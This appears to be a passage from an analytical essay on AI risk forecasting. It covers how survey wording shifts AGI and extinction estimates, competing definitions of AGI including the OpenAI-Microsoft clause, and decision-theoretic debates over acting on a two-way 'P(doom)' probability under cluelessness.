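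Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation therefore can't come later than high-level machine intelligence. But the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 45 years, and full automation a 50 percent chance within 122 years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024), which reported a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, still found the gap. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, which was defined by tasks, by 2047, and of full automation, which was defined by occupations, by 2116. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. Someone who compared the 2022 answer about occupations with the 2023 answer about tasks would think that researchers had brought their forecast forward by 117 years, but 48 of those years come from the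 change between surveys and 69 from the wording.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers gave them before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. But the wording effect doesn't depend on how good AI was at the time. Both questions were in the same survey, so the effect can't be explained by a concept changing over the years. People apparently think of different obstacles when they imagine replacing a surgeon than when they imagine a machine doing "every task".

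The effect is smaller in the questions about extinction. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent for AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10 percent when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but two random groups of researchers shouldn't differ in this direction. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine, much as people give the parts of a broad category more probability than the whole.

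Dividing outcomes into "good or bad" instead of "catastrophe or not" also gives a very different impression. In the same survey, 68.3 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

Even one person's answers can vary this much. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, published several separate estimates in April 2023:

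| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22 percent |
| Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20 percent |
| Humanity has irreversibly ruined its future within the same ten years | 46 percent |

Christiano's 2023 estimates of 22 percent for takeover and 20 percent for mass death are close, but they describe different events. Of the 20 percent for mass death, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. His 46 percent figure combines the 22 percent for takeover, the 9 percent for mass death without takeover, and another 15 percent for futures that go wrong in other ways, such as a permanent dystopia. A slow, irreversible loss of human influence could belong in that last group, though some people would call it a takeover. Someone could accurately quote 20, 22 or 46 percent as his P(doom).

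Probability estimates for extinction alone are usually lower. On the site Metaculus, forecasters in 2026 gave a 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. On this question, a slow loss of influence counts as not-C, and so does an extinction that takes six years. The forecast also depends on how AGI is defined, because the definition determines when the five years begin.

### What counts as AGI

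In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd traces the term "AGI" to about 2007, when Ben Goertzel used it to contrast general AI with systems that could do only a few things, such as play chess. By that standard alone, today's chatbots are general. Most later definitions add a comparison with people but differ on which people and which tasks.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Defining AGI became a practical problem because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that under a 2023 agreement, which became public a year later, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.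 In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI test. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft has a licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison seems right to conclude that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

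The profit test is the clearest case of a changed concept. A narrow product could pass it by selling extremely well, while systems that outperformed people at most work could fail it if competitors offered something similar and drove down the price. The test may have been sensible for a contract about money, but a forecast of AGI as the charter defined it did not apply to AGI as the contract defined it. The panel instead changed who would judge whether AGI had been reached. Anyone who had forecast when the panel would verify AGI was left with an event that probably won't happen, for reasons unrelated to how capable AI becomes.

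Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Definition of AGI* that the criteria for AGI "continually shift", and propose a fixed standard. They define AGI as an AI system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten equally weighted broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. A system that matches people on all ten scores 100 percent and counts as AGI.

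GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Because the ten weights are equal, a system that could never store a new memory could still score 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so their definition isn't a more precise version of OpenAI's. A system could have the abilities of an educated adult but lack the specialised knowledge that most well-paid work requires.

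In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would surely do better on some of the ten abilities. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for solving unfamiliar problems, and in September 2026 GPT-6 scored 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize. But these puzzles don't test whether a system can remember what it learned a month earlier.

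Metaculus defined its terms in advance. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for one system that can do four things:

- pass a version of the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a person
- answer questions that require working out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using images of the pages
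- explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

According to the news site The Decoder, the system must also be able to explain how it works, and all the skills must belong to the same system. The median forecast has moved a long way:

| When forecasters gave it | Median date for "weakly general AI" |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| Some time later | October 2042 |
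| About a year after that | January 2026 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 |

With the criteria fixed, most of this movement must come from changes in what forecasters believe. But the forecast date moved 16 months later between June 2025 and June 2026, while AI systems were improving quickly. One possible reason is that somebody has to test a single system on all four tasks and announce the result, and AI companies have little reason to test theirs on an old video game. Another is that Metaculus's administrators had to settle what kind of Turing test would count. They decided it should be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges, which makes it harder to pass.

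Metaculus also has a question about a more demanding kind of general AI, for which the median forecast in 2026 was November 2030. The medians for the two questions differ by about three years.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October 2026, he expected it in two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in the year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 must derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly anyone could do that, so Hassabis must mean everything that human minds have achieved, not what a typical person can do.

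DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg gave it a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Hassabis's forecast points to late 2028 or 2029. Because their definitions differ, they could give these different dates even if they agreed completely about what AI will be able to do each year.

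| Definition | What the AI has to do | How AI systems stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not met, according to Todd, writing before GPT-6 |
| Metaculus, 2020 | Pass a fixed set of tests as a single system | Question still open |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's contract, 2023 | Be able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Companies dropped the test in April |
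| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Match an educated adult on ten abilities | 57 percent for GPT-5, with no published score for newer models |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years away, according to Hassabis |
| Legg, 2026 | Do the cognitive things people typically can | Not yet, with a 65 percent chance before 2028 |

### Moving the goalposts

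These differences became a public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

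Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang's claim as closer to marketing than measurement, but also accuses independent critics of changing their standards. Marcus had helped write the definition with ten abilities, and Forrester complains that he then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

There is a good case for changing the definition as AI develops. AI systems have turned out to have much more uneven abilities than people. Todd points out that in early 2026 AI systems could win gold at the mathematics Olympiad, but were worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also did badly at running a vending machine when somebody was trying to scam them. Many abilities occur together in people,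 so it had been natural to assume that a machine that could do advanced mathematics could also plan a week's work. A definition that lists memory and planning separately makes explicit the requirements that people had taken for granted.

This defence works for some changes but not all. If ordinary adults already meet a new requirement, it probably belonged to "human-level" all along. Long-term memory and most of the other abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list are examples. If hardly any adult could meet the requirement, as with the Einstein Test, it raises the standard for anyone who had used "human-level" to mean the level of a typical person. Hassabis can fairly reply that he never meant a typical person. But a forecaster who started with Legg's definition and later adopted Hassabis's would have changed the concept, and couldn't keep the 65 percent.

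Todd also expects that even a score of 100 percent on the ten abilities wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to test. He may well be right, and this is an example of open texture, since nobody can list in advance every ability that will turn out to matter. It also makes forecasts hard to prove wrong, because someone who says AGI won't arrive before 2030 can always find another missing ability, and someone who says it will can point to a test that AI has passed. The human standard isn't fixed either. A reader of Todd's essay objected that an expert with mathematical software is far more capable than one with only pencil and paper, so the result depends on which tools the person is allowed.

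Todd's answer is to use "AGI" less and name the ability in question. For example, he gives about a 25 percent chance that AI able to automate AI research will exist before 2029. He thinks this matters more than whether anyone calls the system AGI, because it could speed up all later progress. People may still disagree about borderline cases, such as whether researchers who only choose the topics are doing research. Todd suggests testing this by asking whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers.

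Todd's advice also helps with forecasts of catastrophe, because many people estimate the chance of AGI and then the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Both estimates have to use the same definition of AGI. Suppose someone multiplies Legg's 65 percent for Minimal AGI by their own 20 percent chance of catastrophe given AGI, and gets 13 percent. If they were imagining a much more powerful system when they chose 20 percent, they need the probability of that system instead. If that probability is 25 percent, and weaker systems pose no risk of catastrophe, the answer is 5 percent.

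## Whether a two-way probability is enough to act on

A forecaster who has defined catastrophe (C) and given it a probability of 0.10 still has to decide what to do. That decision depends on how bad C is, how good not-C is, and how much each available action would change them. A 90 percent chance of not-C could mean a 90 percent chance of a wonderful future, or of one that is bad but falls just short of catastrophe.

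### Jeffrey's averages

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a decision theory that works with coarse propositions such as C and not-C. It gives every proposition a value, which is the average value of the more specific ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. An action also counts as a proposition, so the value of an action A is

V(A) = P(C|A) V(C and A) + P(not-C|A) V(not-C and A)

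An action's expected value is the same for any partition, because averaging the parts of a divided cell, weighted by their probabilities, gives the cell's value. Two cells are therefore enough to act on, provided the forecaster knows the average value of each cell under each action.

Suppose a catastrophe (C) is worth 0. Not-C includes good futures worth 100, in which people share the benefits of AI widely, and bad futures worth −50, in which a dictator uses AI to stay in power. The forecaster doesn't count dictatorship as a catastrophe, although it is worth less than C. A government is considering moving all advanced AI research into one secure laboratory, which would make a catastrophe less likely and a dictatorship more likely.

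| | P(C) | Bad share of not-C | Average value of not-C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 0.10 | 30% | 55 | 0.90 × 55 = 49.5 |
| With the policy | 0.08 | 35% | 47.5 | 0.92 × 47.5 = 43.7 |

The policy cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fifth but makes things worse on average. If the bad share of not-C had stayed at 30 percent, the expected value would have risen to 50.6, but an increase in that share to about 30.8 percent is enough to cancel the gain. Someone who knew only the probability of catastrophe with and without the policy would have chosen the policy. This problem would remain even if the credence in C never changed when people thought of new scenarios.

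### Hypotheses too coarse to value

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that nobody can know these averages well enough if they aim to do good impartially, which means counting the consequences for everyone affected, however distant. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge range of futures. The AI might or might not have experiences, and it might cooperate with other civilisations or fight them. According to DiGiovanni, picking one number for the average value of all these futures is arbitrary, because the evidence supports many other numbers just as well.

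His argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, to give it a higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no basis for expecting the idealised value of one action to be higher than, lower than or equal to the other's. Third, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. He concludes that we should suspend judgment about which actions are impartially better.

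DiGiovanni uses imprecise credences, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The person divides each hypothesis into finer versions, gives each version a value, and keeps every probability function that the evidence allows. An action then has an expected value for each function, and it is better than another action only if its expected value is higher under every function.

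Suppose the evidence allows any bad share between 25 and 40 percent under the laboratory policy. The policy's expected value could then be anything from 36.8 to 57.5, compared with 49.5 for doing nothing, so it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two aren't equal either. If they were, adding 1 to the policy's value would make it the right choice, but that only moves the range to between 37.8 and 58.5, which still includes 49.5.

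DiGiovanni considers whether an exhaustive list of categories would help. He answers that people would still have to think about specific scenarios to value each category, so each category would need its own catch-all. Dung's objection to survival stories also applies to values, because a category can include a future that nobody considered when valuing it.

DiGiovanni's example is AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Suppose this research lowers the probability of a future permanently shaped by misaligned AI by 2 percentage points. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to a future shaped by benevolent humans, 0.1 to one shaped by malevolent humans, and 0.9 to all other futures. On his scale, the misaligned AI future is worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2, and the others 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the research adds 0.0058 to the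 expected value of the future. If it is worth only 0.2, the research subtracts 0.0122.

The second result requires a future run by misaligned AI to be worth more than three times as much as one run by benevolent people, which is hard to accept. But the sign can change without that assumption. In another of his cases, the misaligned AI future is worth 0 and the benevolent one 0.6, and the research does harm because it makes the misaligned AI future half a percentage point more likely.

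Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argued that many priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, are hard to reconcile with the maximality rule. This rule permits any action unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible probability function. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni accepts that the rule permits a very wide range of actions. He suggests that the fault is in trying to judge actions by all their consequences, not in the rule. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, are unaffected.

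### Replies to DiGiovanni

One reply is to insist on sharp credences, meaning a single number for each proposition. The philosopher Adam Elga argues for them with two bets on a proposition H, offered one right after the other. The first loses you $10 if H is true and wins you $15 if it is false. The second wins you $15 if H is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. With a sharp credence in H, you will always want at least one of the bets, because the first is worth taking if your credence is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4. But if your credence is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, under the maximality rule you may refuse both and give up the certain $5.

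This is a problem for imprecise credences, although their defenders can answer that you should consider the two bets together. For AI policy, a sharp credence always gives an answer, but the answer may depend on details nobody can justify. A forecaster who puts the bad share under the laboratory policy at 30 percent should support the policy, and one who puts it at 31 percent should oppose it. DiGiovanni accepts that people have to choose something, but denies that this gives them an impartial reason for their choice.

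Another reply is that the argument proves too much. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism, such as doubting that the external world exists. If we gave up every conclusion we couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, we would have almost no beliefs left. Nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might kill them, but people still eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni answers that we understand sandwiches well and have eaten many of them safely, so what we don't know is very unlikely to matter. We have neither advantage with the far future, which is a large difference, though one of degree.

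Thornley (2026) challenges the first premise in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Suppose you are so clueless about a claim X that your admissible credences in it run from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can choose an action that saves 100 lives if X is true, one that saves 100 lives if X is false, or one that saves one life for certain. You can also toss a fair coin to choose between the first two.

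| Option | Expected lives saved if P(X) = 0.005 | If P(X) = 0.5 | If P(X) = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss the coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each bet does worse than saving one life under some admissible credence, so DiGiovanni's first premise gives you no reason to prefer either bet to saving one life. Thornley finds this implausible because saving one life isn't the best option under any credence.

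Even someone who keeps the premise should prefer the coin to saving one life, because the coin does better on every admissible credence. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't best on any admissible probability function, some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. So we can be justified in preferring some actions to others. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one admissible function, such as the function you would give if forced to name numbers. On this view, a forecaster could use 0.10.

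This is harder to apply to real choices. Thornley's example is a $5 donation to a charity, which seems unlikely to be better than both a $4.99 and a $5.01 donation. A commenter pointed out that an action that doesn't beat its neighbours isn't necessarily worse than any of the alternatives, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. Jesse Clifton, a judge in the competition that the essay won, also objects that being best on one function is weak support for an action. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, where the best choice is to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development.

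Magnus Vinding suggests a more gradual standard in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Under the maximality rule, a single probability function that ranks the actions differently can turn a clear preference into no preference. One of Vinding's alternatives divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by half the ranges' combined width. For the laboratory policy, with a range of 36.8 to 57.5, this gives about −0.23, a slight preference for doing nothing.

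DiGiovanni replies that the ends of the ranges may be as arbitrary as a single number. If the range for the bad share were 20 to 36 percent instead of 25 to 40 percent, the score would become about +0.35 and favour the policy. Clifton adds that the ranking of two actions can reverse when the same background consequences are added to both. Vinding accepts this, but thinks the maximality rule has worse implications.

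Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is weak evidence that the replies fail.

### Should policymakers use the probabilities?

Governments need to justify their policies to the public, even though they needn't be impartial altruists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. Insurers use past cases to estimate the risk of car accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has happened. Scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That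 leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork in this case.

Guesses about the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a strong record of forecasting other events. This gap remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

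A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence. The number is so high partly because the two answer different questions, and only one in a hundred of those questions is about an event with a probability below 1 percent. If both answered the same questions, all about rare events, roughly a thousand would be enough, but nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble extinction from AI.

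Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". Rejecting restrictions doesn't follow from their argument. As one reader commented, the uncertainty applies in both directions. If the forecasts are this unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and policies should also work if the risk is high. Alexander makes a similar complaint about Cowen. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and someone who thinks the burden lies with the companies building AI will not accept it.

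*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking for more than one number. For example, you might have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? | Belief | 1/6 |
| How much room does the evidence against a star leave? | Plausibility | 4/6 |
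| How likely is a star, judging by the faces you have seen? | Probability | 1/3 |

Belief counts only the face you know has a star, while Plausibility also counts the three you haven't seen. The gap between them, 3/6, measures your ignorance. Lohn would have experts give three numbers that sum to 1: their certainty in catastrophe, their certainty in no catastrophe, and their ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

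Separating ignorance from belief can show what a disagreement is about. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group gave AI catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and a concerned group gave it 0.25. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005 in catastrophe. The sceptics might have a Belief of 0.4995 in no catastrophe, while the concerned group has only 0.0015 and assigns nearly all the rest to ignorance. The groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it.

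Lohn also describes rules for combining independent experts. Suppose one is 15 percent confident of catastrophe and another 20 percent. The result depends on what they mean by the rest:

| The remaining 85 and 80 percent | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
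| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

When the experts contradict each other, Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance. Neither rule is suitable if both experts have read the same articles, because it would count the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging in such cases.

These tools help describe what experts know, but they don't remove the guesswork. Lohn admits that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable" and that the rules can give paradoxical results. The formula for turning the three numbers back into a probability is also doubtful, because it divides certainty in catastrophe by the total certainty either way. Someone with very slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it would get a probability of 1 for catastrophe. And since the three numbers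 cover only C and not-C, they can't show whether a government's policy will make the futures inside not-C worse.

### When a rough credence is enough

A defender of the two-way split can reply that none of this matters much if C is bad enough. Let *p* be the probability of C without a policy and *q* the probability with it. Let *c* be the value of C, *v* the average value of not-C without the policy and *w* the average with it. The policy raises expected value if

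(*p* − *q*)(*w* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*v* − *w*)

The left side is the gain from making C less likely, and the right side is the loss from making not-C worse. With C worth 0, the laboratory policy gains 0.95 and loses 6.75. It becomes worthwhile if C is worth less than −290. If C is worth less than −4,775, the policy is worthwhile even if it turns every future in not-C into a dictatorship. The forecaster then doesn't need to know anything about the shares inside not-C, and the policy passes DiGiovanni's test because it is better on every admissible function.

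The forecaster also doesn't need an exact credence in C. If the probability fell from 0.05 to 0.03 instead of from 0.10 to 0.08, the threshold would be about −5,040 instead of −4,775. The size of the cut matters far more. If the policy lowered the probability by only 0.2 percentage points, C would have to be worth less than about −47,300. If C were infinitely bad, any cut would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the stakes are infinite.

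P(doom) doesn't measure how much an action would reduce the risk. Another reader of their essay gives the example of an asteroid that we would certainly deflect. The probability that it kills us is about zero only because we would act, so it would be a mistake to conclude that we needn't. With AI, it is hard even to define doing nothing, since companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. It can also be unclear whether an action would raise or lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, the case against those restrictions is stronger the worse C is.

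Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggests starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, then adding uncertainty and risks of backfiring step by step to see where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. This seems a good way to examine a policy. Few people would need a precise credence to refuse to press the button, but a law that might slow down one country's AI companies is many steps from that case.

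The defender also needs C to be far worse than anything likely in not-C. DiGiovanni would deny this for an impartial altruist, since he thinks a future shaped by malevolent humans could be worse than one shaped by misaligned AI. A government that mainly looks after people alive today can accept this assumption more easily, at least if C means that AI kills nearly all of them. The assumption is less plausible if C also includes comfortable dependence on AI. A policy could then lower the probability of C by preventing only that mild outcome, and gain very little. So anyone who wants to act on a two-way probability should divide outcomes by how bad they are. A permanent dictatorship belongs in C if it is about as bad as extinction, and comfortable dependence belongs in not-C if it isn't.
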